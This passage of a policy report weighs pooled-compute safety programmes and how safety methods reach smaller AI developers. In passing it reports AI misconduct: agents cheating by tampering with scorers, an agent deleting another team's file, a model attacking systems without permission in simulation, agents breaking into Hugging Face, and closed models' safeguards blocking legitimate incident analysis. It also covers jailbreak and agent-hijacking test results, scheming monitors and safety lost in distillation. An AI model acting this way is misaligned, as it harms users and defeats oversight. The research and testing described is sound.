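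The AI Safety Fund approached its first grantees directly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). It opened later rounds to applications. Its *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity research offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 to universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies. Grantees had to finish within a year and were expected to share their results openly unless that would be dangerous. Applicants could criticise the companies that paid for the fund and remain eligible.

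Grantees may study only models that companies have already deployed. This makes the fund easy for labs to support, since they don't have to reveal anything about their next models. But a researcher cannot use a grant to find out when a model in training first learned to cheat, or to test a model that a lab held back as too dangerous to release.

In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund named 11 new grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Together, the grantees had received over $5 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Apollo Research is building monitors that detect when AI agents scheme against their users. The monitors do this without looking inside the model. Another grantee, Morgan State University, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

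The announcement came almost 11 months after the deadline for cybersecurity proposals, although some grantees may have received their money sooner. If a lab replaces its best model every 120 days, as assumed earlier, it would have done so twice in that time and been close to a third. A facility this slow would be of little use for studying the newest models.

The fund's early output is mostly tests that any lab can run on its own models. The nonprofit SecureBio wrote 322 questions, many with original photographs, to measure whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. SecureBio's questions are available to labs' safety teams, regulators and academics, but in June 2025 the Nemesys prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them could help an attacker, according to the Frontier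 Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, originally ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so an industry body now manages grants for research on its own members' models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

It is encouraging that four competitors paid into the same fund and let someone else choose the research, but this is much weaker evidence that they would pool chips. The whole fund, including the philanthropists' share, is less than a tenth of what a 1 percent contribution would cost Anthropic in a year, so no lab had much to gain by free riding.

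### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger programme called the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its money comes from labs, governments and charities. The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million after more donors joined, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.

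Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, universities, nonprofits and companies could apply for grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. They first sent a short outline. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with an assigned expert, and a separate panel judged the result. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. If the grants used all of the £27 million available, they averaged £450,000.

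The guidance also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. OpenAI says its money had no influence on the selection process and only paid for more of the projects that had already passed expert review. Both can be true, but a shared facility would need a firmer rule, because researchers would soon stop proposing to look for flaws in a lab's model if that lab could mark down their proposals.

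Some of the Alignment Project's support comes as compute. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the government invited other companies to contribute computing resources. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also provided compute. This makes the project the closest of these cases to a shared safety facility, although researchers get credits for cloud machines and model use, not time on a lab's own research cluster.

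Credits can be especially useful to small groups because the project usually pays its cash grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report their progress. A university can cover a month of chip rental while it waits, but a nonprofit with three employees might not be able to. With credits, the nonprofit could start an experiment immediately.

Many of the first projects come from fields that need few chips, such as mathematics and economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying how to design incentives for AI systems, and what those systems should remember or forget. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model comes out. Of these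 projects, theirs is the most likely to benefit from a big cluster, because they want to try the method at a meaningful scale.

OpenAI's money arrived only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the project's results. But continuity is already a problem. The UK AI Security Institute first promised another round of applications for the summer, then wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who hires a team for three years needs more certainty than that, which is an argument for giving a shared facility several years of compute at the start.

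A pool of labs could adopt the selection process almost unchanged, but probably not the level of commitment. Each donor chose its own amount, and most of what the labs gave up was money they could easily spare.

### A cluster for outside researchers

By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used the Center for AI Safety's shared cluster to produce 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the center's *AISN #45*. Other researchers had cited the papers more than 4,000 times.

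One well-known paper showed that an automated method could get around the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to work out that B is A. A third proposed better ways to detect malicious Android apps. All three are useful, but the last two are only loosely related to preventing serious harm from AI, so the number of papers overstates the amount of research on that problem.

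The experiments were small. If the cluster ran 256 chips continuously throughout 2024, that year's 77 papers used an average of about 29,000 chip-hours each. The 5,000-chip facility described earlier could supply that in about six hours. Researchers with that much more compute would need different kinds of projects as well as more of them.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* are much stricter about a project's purpose than about how many chips it uses. Researchers can use the cluster only for projects the staff have approved, and may lose access if they do anything else. The rules exclude work that makes models generally more capable, even if it also makes them safer. But an approved project has no limit on its total chip-hours. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without asking, and access lasts four or eight months before the staff review it.

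Those reviews take place in February, June and October, just after the deadlines for the main machine-learning conferences. Demand peaks before each deadline, when researchers may be unable to reserve chips. A shared facility with many academic users would have the same peaks. In the quieter months, the labs' own researchers could use it for long experiments, or the labs could take back some of their chips and return them before the next deadline.

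The Center for AI Safety's compute probably enabled much work that researchers at universities with few chips could not otherwise have done, since the Center describes much of the work as too expensive to run without it. It probably made less difference for users at Stanford, Berkeley and ETH Zurich, who had better chances of finding chips elsewhere. At one stage the Center took new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

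A pool could adopt the approval rules and the regular reviews, but it might have more disputes. In this example, a single nonprofit runs the machines and decides who uses them. In a pool, five labs would have to agree on what counts as capability research, and a lab might threaten to take back its chips if the staff rejected its project.

The next table compares these programmes with the contributions discussed earlier. The comparison uses an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour and counts each of the Center's older chips as about a third of an H100.

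| Source of compute | H100s it could run for a year |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's cluster, 80 older chips | 25 |
| AWS credits for the Alignment Project, if researchers use all £5 million | 300 |
| AI Safety Fund, if it spent all $10 million on chips | 460 |
| Alignment Project, if it spent all £27 million on chips | 1,650 |
| 1 percent of Anthropic's chips | 11,900 |
| 1 percent of the five biggest labs' chips | 61,000 |

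The two funds pay for salaries as well as chips, so the amounts they spend on chips are lower than their totals. None of these programmes has asked a lab to give up enough compute to slow its own research noticeably.

### A standards body without shared chips

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

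By early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not announced the launch of their planned AI safety organisation. The fullest public account of the plan is 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The organisation would support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how labs should carry out their existing promises. These reports do not mention shared compute or joint research.

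That could change, because the companies' working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it may lack the resources to keep up. To run its own tests, the authority would need chips, staff and access to unreleased models, as would a shared safety facility. Even then, it would be checking finished models rather than developing better safety methods.

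Certification may come too late for the first audits. The labs have already agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, so if the authority opens in 2027, they will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any. Two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also rely on independent organisations to check models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so Congress might eventually decide what such auditors have to do.

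A pool could use the authority's auditors to check contributions, and its incident reports to decide which dangers to study first. But the authority's membership would be a poor starting point for the pool. 李 reports that Meta and most developers of open models are not expected to be among the first companies the authority assesses, and some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards. Meta has almost a million H100-equivalents, so a pool that left it out would lose a large contribution and a possible critic.

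### SEMATECH and its members' own research

Research consortia in older industries have longer records. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a consortium called SEMATECH because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The US Department of Defense added about $100 million a year, roughly matching the members' combined payments.

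Because payments had a minimum and a maximum, smaller companies paid a larger share of their sales. A company with sales of $500 million paid $5 million, or 1 percent. One with sales of $50 million paid the $1 million minimum, or 2 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid the $15 million maximum, or half a percent. T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker, attacked the consortium as a subsidy for his largest competitors.

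AI labs could use a similar formula. Auditors already check their sales, but nobody routinely checks how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came to about $32.6 billion at an annual rate, so 1 percent would be $326 million a year. One percent of its compute would cost less, either $179 million a year based on the company's reported expense or $261 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Under SEMATECH's old ceiling, Anthropic would pay only $15 million, or about 0.05 percent of its revenue. The formula would also need a definition of AI revenue for Google, which earns most of its money from other products.

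The members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together in a shared factory. But those processes were among their most valuable secrets, and the companies were reluctant to share them with rivals. The consortium gradually moved its money towards improving the machines and materials that all chipmakers bought from outside suppliers. Better machines helped every member without requiring any of them to reveal its own processes.

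LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. Some of the departing companies complained that the new agenda did too little for them. The other members stayed, and in 1994 the board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied how SEMATECH membership affected companies' own research spending. Members' total spending should rise if the consortium committed them to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fall if it mainly let them share work that each had been doing separately. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers before and after the consortium began, and estimated that membership reduced the members' research spending by about $300 million a year in total.

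The estimated fall in SEMATECH members' research spending was about three times the government's annual contribution. Irwin and Klenow saw the fall as support for the sharing explanation, in which companies could get the same research for less money. If so, the members would have had good reason to pay for the consortium themselves, and the subsidy may have added little research. SEMATECH's survival after the federal money ended fits this explanation. The estimate is less certain than one from a controlled experiment, because members and non-members may have changed their budgets for unrelated reasons.

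A fall of this kind could be good or bad for AI labs. Suppose three labs each spend $50 million on the same test for sabotage, then form a pool that runs it once for $60 million. They save $90 million and lose only the benefit of repeating the test. But if each lab had been studying a different danger, and all three dropped their projects when they joined, they would save the same amount and most of the research would be lost. Budgets alone would not distinguish these cases, so the people running a pool would need to know which experiments its members had stopped as well as how much they had cut.

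SEMATECH's change of agenda may be its most useful lesson. AI labs would probably find it easiest to work together on things they all use and none of them sells, such as software for monitoring agents or secure machines for outside researchers. They would be slower to share details of how they train models, even if safety researchers badly wanted them.

The fact that SEMATECH's members kept paying after 1996 is weak evidence that AI labs would do the same. Better machines helped chipmakers produce more chips at lower cost, so they could see the benefit in their accounts within a few years. Long-term safety research may never make money for the lab that funds it.

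### Borrowed supercomputers in the pandemic

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is a closer match in one respect, because its members lent computing time instead of paying dues. The White House, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and IBM set it up in about a week in March 2020. The lenders included national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, NASA, universities, and companies such as IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The consortium eventually had 43 members, whose systems together had roughly 50,000 graphics chips, though each lender made only part of its capacity available.

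Researchers submitted a proposal of a few pages through a single website. A panel of scientists judged whether the project was sound and likely to help against the virus. A second group then matched the project with a suitable machine, whose owner gave the researchers an account. The reviewers worked quickly, so a project could start while its question still mattered.

The consortium supported more than 100 projects. Some teams simulated how existing drugs might attach to the virus's proteins, while others modelled how droplets travel through a room or how outbreaks would fill hospitals. Late in 2020 the consortium began to favour projects that might improve patients' treatment within six months.

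The number of projects is a better measure of how fast the lenders acted than of how many patients they helped. It is hard to trace a widely used treatment to the borrowed computers, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two months before the consortium existed. Some of the researchers could have got time on public supercomputers through the usual channels, though probably not as soon.

A safety facility could copy the single application and the separate matching step. A researcher who wanted to test a monitor on hundreds of small models would not have to know which lab had suitable old chips to spare. The facility could approve the project first and then find the machines. Each lab would also keep control of its own hardware, as the pandemic lenders did.

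The generosity would be harder to reproduce among frontier labs. IBM didn't lose customers to Google by letting a university use its computers to study a virus, and taxpayers had already paid for the national laboratories' machines so that scientists could use them. A frontier lab would be lending chips it wanted for its own research, and a rival might benefit most from the results. The pandemic teams also brought their own software and data, while many safety researchers would need access to the lab's newest model. Labs would find that much harder to grant than computer time, because the model is their most valuable product.

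The emergency also helped because everyone could see it and nobody expected it to last forever. Lenders could offer spare computing time for a few months without deciding who would pay for a permanent programme. Labs might respond just as quickly after a serious AI accident, but long-term safety research is supposed to happen before one, when labs can easily postpone lending their chips.

### What happened when utilities began to compete

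American electricity companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute in 1972, after senators proposed a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. The companies preferred to run the research themselves. Membership was voluntary, and each member's dues depended mainly on how much electricity it sold.

At a hypothetical rate of a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, a company that sold 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay $2 million in dues. State regulators usually let companies recover their dues through customers' bills, so a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would contribute $1. Most of the companies were also local monopolies, so an electricity company in Ohio lost nothing when one in Texas used the same research to build a better power line.

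Both advantages weakened in the 1990s, when Congress and federal regulators opened wholesale electricity markets to competition and some states let customers choose their supplier. A company could no longer be sure of passing its research costs on to customers if its competitors did not share those costs, and it had more reason to keep useful findings to itself. Many members cut their payments, and some left.

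The Institute had originally offered one broad membership that funded all its programmes. It responded to the losses by letting companies choose and pay for programmes separately. This helped keep members who would otherwise have left, but it favoured research that would soon be useful to the companies paying for it. Long-term work that might help the whole industry became harder to fund.

AI labs already compete intensely, so they are more like the electricity companies after the change than before it. If they could choose programmes individually, several would probably support research on reliable coding agents and leave research on deception to others. A pool could let each lab direct part of its compute on the condition that it also supports a common programme. For example, each lab might choose the topics for 40 percent of its contribution, while an independent panel assigned the other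 60 percent.

Passing the cost on to customers would also be harder for a lab, since they could switch to a competitor that contributed nothing.

The Institute's origin may be more relevant to AI than its later success at collecting dues. The electricity companies agreed to pool their money when they thought Congress might otherwise tax them and choose the research. AI labs now face a California bill that would let a regulator set the minimum compute they must devote to safety. A lab that expected such a bill to pass might choose to help write the rules of a pool rather than wait for the state to set the share.

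## Whether safety methods reach developers with fewer resources

A shared facility could publish everything it learned and still do little for smaller developers, who would have to fit each safety method to their own models, pay to run it, and accept any harm it does to their products. Diffusion is the spread of a method to other developers who use it in practice, so downloads and citations measure it poorly. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many developers leave free methods unused, and that lack of money is only part of the reason.

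### How a method travels

Publishing a paper is the cheapest way to share a safety method. Papers explain the idea, but often leave out the data, the code and the failed attempts that taught the researchers how to make it work. Open tools and datasets save other developers some of the work of filling those gaps. In July 2026, Nvidia, Hugging Face, IBM and other companies founded an alliance to build and share open security tools for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

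Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A start-up that builds on one gets whatever safety training the developer gave the model, including any refusals, at no extra cost. Frontier labs also run separate filters to catch dangerous requests and answers, but those filters don't come with the weights.

People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them. This probably helps small developers less than frontier labs, which can pay more for scarce safety researchers. Companies may copy one another's safety practices to avoid losing recruits, as Amodei says, but a start-up that doesn't compete for those recruits has little reason to copy them.

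Customers can demand safer models if they can compare them, but they sometimes want fewer safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, SiliconANGLE reported. A small developer could reasonably conclude that stricter refusals would drive customers away.

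Laws can require safety measures that customers don't ask for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety frameworks as US and European compliance deadlines approached. These frameworks are written plans for finding and handling serious risks. The other four companies had no safety framework.

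Weaker practices spread too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's weakening of its pledge had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

### A training method and a testing tool

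Deliberative alignment is a training method that OpenAI described in December 2024, after using it on its o1 reasoning models. A model reads a written safety policy and reasons about how it applies to a request before answering. Developers then train the model on the best examples of this reasoning and the resulting answers, with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them.

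In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models trained partly with deliberative alignment. A start-up could download the models without repeating the training. By April 2026 researchers were applying the method to Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's written reasoning, and their safety depended on which teacher was used.

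Even the most capable student model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 48 to 57 percent of its general usefulness when it learned from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion. A developer that could afford only a small teacher might make its model safer but too weak to be a viable product. A model that gave an unsafe answer often gave a safe one when asked again. A developer could therefore generate several answers and choose the safest, but five answers take about five times as much computing as one.

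The method therefore went from OpenAI's paper to tests on another company's open models in at most 16 months. But those tests were research experiments and don't show that any smaller developer had put the method into a product.

The testing tool spread in the opposite direction, from a government to the labs. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool built on Inspect, in which one AI plays the people and computer systems that the tested model deals with. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used Inspect to test GLM-5.2, including on a rebuilt version of a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University. AISI then used Petri to test whether OpenAI's newest model would attack systems it had no permission to touch, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned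 supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. Petri simulated all the systems, so the model could do no real harm.

The testing software Inspect had been free for two years when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai published its own coding results for the model but, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none for its safeguards, its hacking ability or its resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent. The price of the software is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. Two governments and a frontier lab used Inspect because they wanted the results, but a developer that gains little from publishing a bad result may not want them.

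### When adoption pays

A pool can pay to discover a method, but each developer normally has to pay to adapt it and run it. Suppose a method costs $50 million to develop, $1 million to adapt to a particular model, and 5 percent of whatever the adopter spends on running its models. The adopter spends $10 million a year on that, so the method adds $500,000 a year. Adoption pays if

B > A / T + r × C

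B is the method's yearly value to the adopter, A is the cost of adapting it, T is the number of years before the adopter has to adapt it again, r is the fraction by which the method raises running costs, and C is what the adopter spends on running its models. If the adaptation lasts three years, the method has to be worth more than $833,000 a year.

If the same company also had to develop the method, the threshold would be $17.5 million a year, nearly twice what it spends on running its models, so it would never develop the method itself. The pool makes adoption possible, but the company still faces the $833,000.

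Suppose the method would prevent $1.75 million of expected losses a year, but 60 percent of those losses would fall on people outside the company. The company would save only $700,000, so it would turn down a method that does more good than it costs. It would adopt the method if doing so brought in a customer worth another $200,000 of profit a year, or if a law made it pay for more of the harm.

The adaptation may last less than three years. A developer that replaces its model every year and has to adapt the method each time needs a benefit of $1.5 million a year. Size also matters, and the next table shows its effect for an adaptation that lasts three years.

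| Adopter's yearly spending on running models | Yearly cost of the method | Share of that spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $383,000 | 38% |
| $10 million | $833,000 | 8.3% |
| $1 billion | $50.3 million | 5.0% |

The cost of adapting a safety method burdens the smallest companies most. A big lab hardly notices it and worries about the extra 5 percent in running costs. A facility that wanted to help start-ups should therefore publish methods that are easy to adapt, even if they cost a bit more to run. Frontier labs would prefer methods that are cheaper to run, even if adapting them takes more work.

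A pool could also cover adaptation. Many start-ups build on the same few open-weight models, so the facility could adapt a method to one of them and publish the result. If 20 start-ups split the $1 million cost, the company in the example would pay $50,000, and its yearly threshold would fall from $833,000 to about $517,000, so it would adopt the method. But a start-up that had changed the shared model heavily might still need to redo some of the work.

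These sums leave out harm to the product. If the adopter earns $15 million a year and a poorly designed safeguard reduces its sales by 4 percent, it loses $600,000, more than it pays to run the method. One common fault is refusing harmless requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a promising remedy, in which a student model learns from a teacher model that refuses almost everything. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not learn this behavior.

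### What survives copying

Developers with little money often start from someone else's model. They may train it further on their own data, or use distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Safety mostly doesn't pass from teacher to student along with everything else, so small developers can't count on getting it at almost no extra cost.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three teacher-student pairs of open models using a public set of harmless instructions. The students already had safety training. The researchers tried both the usual chat format for the training text, which has special markers to show who is speaking, and a plain format without them. They then measured how often each student complied with harmful requests. The table gives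 the test on which each student's safety fell the most.

| Student and test | Complied before | After, chat format | After, plain format | Share of the gain in usefulness kept with plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% | 53% |
| Gemma, 2 billion, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% | 23% |

Changing the format requires no extra resources and protects much of the safety training, but the student learns less, so a start-up that distils a model to make it more useful will be tempted to use the chat format. Ordinary further training on the same data, without a teacher, did similar damage to Gemma's safety training, and the model then complied with 53 percent of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench.

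Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's format, but their results suggest that the combination of teacher and student formats matters. When only Gemma's student used the chat format, it complied with 18 percent of the requests. The rate reached 51 percent only when the teacher used it too. The experiment ran on four consumer graphics cards, so a small developer could easily do this kind of damage by accident.

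A medical example turned out worse. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a student model only on answers from Meditron, a medical language model, and then gave it 50 harmful medical prompts. The student gave 43 unsafe answers, more than Meditron (33) or the model the student was built from (23). The test was small, though, and Meditron was a poor model to copy.

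In distillation, a teacher model can pass on unwanted behaviors more reliably than good ones. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a student model acquired hidden traits from an altered teacher, even though the training data was unrelated to those traits. A developer that checked the data for harmful content would have found none.

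Retraining can repair the damage that distillation does to a model's safety. In *DART* (2026), which is about when a model should treat groups of people differently, the student model learned its teacher's reasoning but lost the teacher's unstated limits on what to say. The researchers then looked for harmful answers and retrained the student to fix them. The final model was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the baseline, and its answers were less toxic. So a small developer can distil a model safely, but it has to test the student and pay for the retraining.

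### Official tests of Chinese open-weight models

In 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with public jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The models gave detailed help with phishing, malicious software and other forbidden tasks in 95 to 100 percent of tests, while US models did so in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The US models included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so a developer that publishes a model's weights can still train it to resist jailbreaks.

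GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. None of the 31 publicly known attacks for taking over an agent worked on it. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

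These results show that Z.ai, which had $105 million of revenue in 2025, could train a model to resist known attacks fairly well. Z.ai is not a poor company, though, since investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. The results also come from different developers and different tests, so they don't prove that Chinese open-weight models are getting safer in general.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own machines, without any filters that Z.ai might run for its customers, but tested the US models with their public filters on. This makes the comparison unfair as a measure of Z.ai's training but realistic for anyone who downloads the model. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, so even a perfect score would apply only to those who left the safeguards in place.

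Later in 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32 percent on the software-attack test, according to CAISI, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2 months earlier. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

When a frontier lab's model gains a new capability, the related safety methods need to reach open-weight developers before their own models catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Moonshot model whose weights came out in November matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. If a pooled-compute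 facility shared a safety finding only with its members for the first year, open-weight developers would probably reach the capability before they could read how to make it safe.

### Whether resources explain the gaps

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The next table shows the grades alongside Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips the five biggest labs use.

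| Company | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Published safety framework | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes | 1,190,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | 1,583,000 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | Yes | 996,000 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | No | Outside the top five |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | No | Outside the top five |
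| xAI (SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's figures) | 0.65 | F | Yes | 615,000 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | No | Outside the top five |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | Outside the top five |

The three labs with the most chips have the three highest scores, so resources seem to help. But xAI scored below Z.ai, even though renting xAI's chips for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about 130 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which a company with that much compute could have afforded.

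The overall scores also favour companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and a survey, which xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. It says it cannot always tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The grade for current harms depends more on how models behave, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta on it. But that grade also counts lawsuits and scandals, which a company with billions of users is more likely to attract.

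Measuring the models directly avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or by doing something they should not to reach their goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was asked to free up space on a shared machine deleted a large file that another team was using.

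OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 percent. The gap between the two Google models is almost 55 percentage points, larger than the gap of about 36 points between Neon and the worst open-weight model. Google did not lack money or chips, so a shortage of either does not explain Flash's high rate.

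Google may have learned how to reduce cheating after it released Flash, which belongs to an earlier generation, or it may have put less effort into Flash, which it sells as faster and cheaper than its largest models. Generation seems to matter at Anthropic too, where Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. A method that reaches a company's best model may take months to reach its cheapest one, which could have more users.

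Smaller models may also be harder to train out of cheating, which would be a problem for developers that can afford only small ones. Two models from one company are too little evidence to settle this. A better test would compare a large and a small model from the same generation, trained in the same way, and a shared facility could easily pay for it.

The best open-weight model had a cheating rate of 16.6 percent, slightly lower than the 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. That difference is too small to mean much, because the test has only 25 scenarios and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has some interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

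The order changes in another Gray Swan test, which measures whether an attacker can control an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks. One of Nvidia's open-weight models was the worst, with attackers succeeding 94.3 percent of the time over 15 attempts, even though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world. Resources let a developer work on a problem, but its managers still have to choose to do so.

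### Exempting small developers

Laws that require safety work often exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The exemption makes sense for paperwork. If writing and updating a framework cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 percent of it, and a company with $10 million would spend 20 percent. The smaller company would probably do more good by spending the money on tests and filters.

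A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, though. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace it would not pass $500 million until 2028. Yet CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good at hacking as a frontier model from four months earlier. Open-weight developers also earn nothing from most of the people who run their models, so their revenue can stay small while their models spread widely.

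A limit based on training compute would miss different companies, those that use distillation to produce capable models with far less compute. Lawmakers could instead base the limit on what a model can do, but then someone would have to test every model that might exceed it.

A lighter duty for exempt companies might work better than none. The law could require any developer that releases a model above a certain capability to run a short set of standard safety tests and publish the results. With free software such as Inspect, this would cost far less than a full framework. Customers could then see which companies had done badly. A shared facility could write the tests and keep some questions secret so developers could not train their models to pass.

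Companies might still run the tests carelessly or misread the results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's evaluations of what models can do. A model that cheats can appear to have a skill it lacks, so a start-up without an experienced tester could publish a wrong score in good faith.

Mistral's last place suggests that relying on law alone is risky, because rules change little until a regulator enforces them. The EU has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, but Mistral, its leading AI company, had no published safety framework.

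### Helping followers catch up

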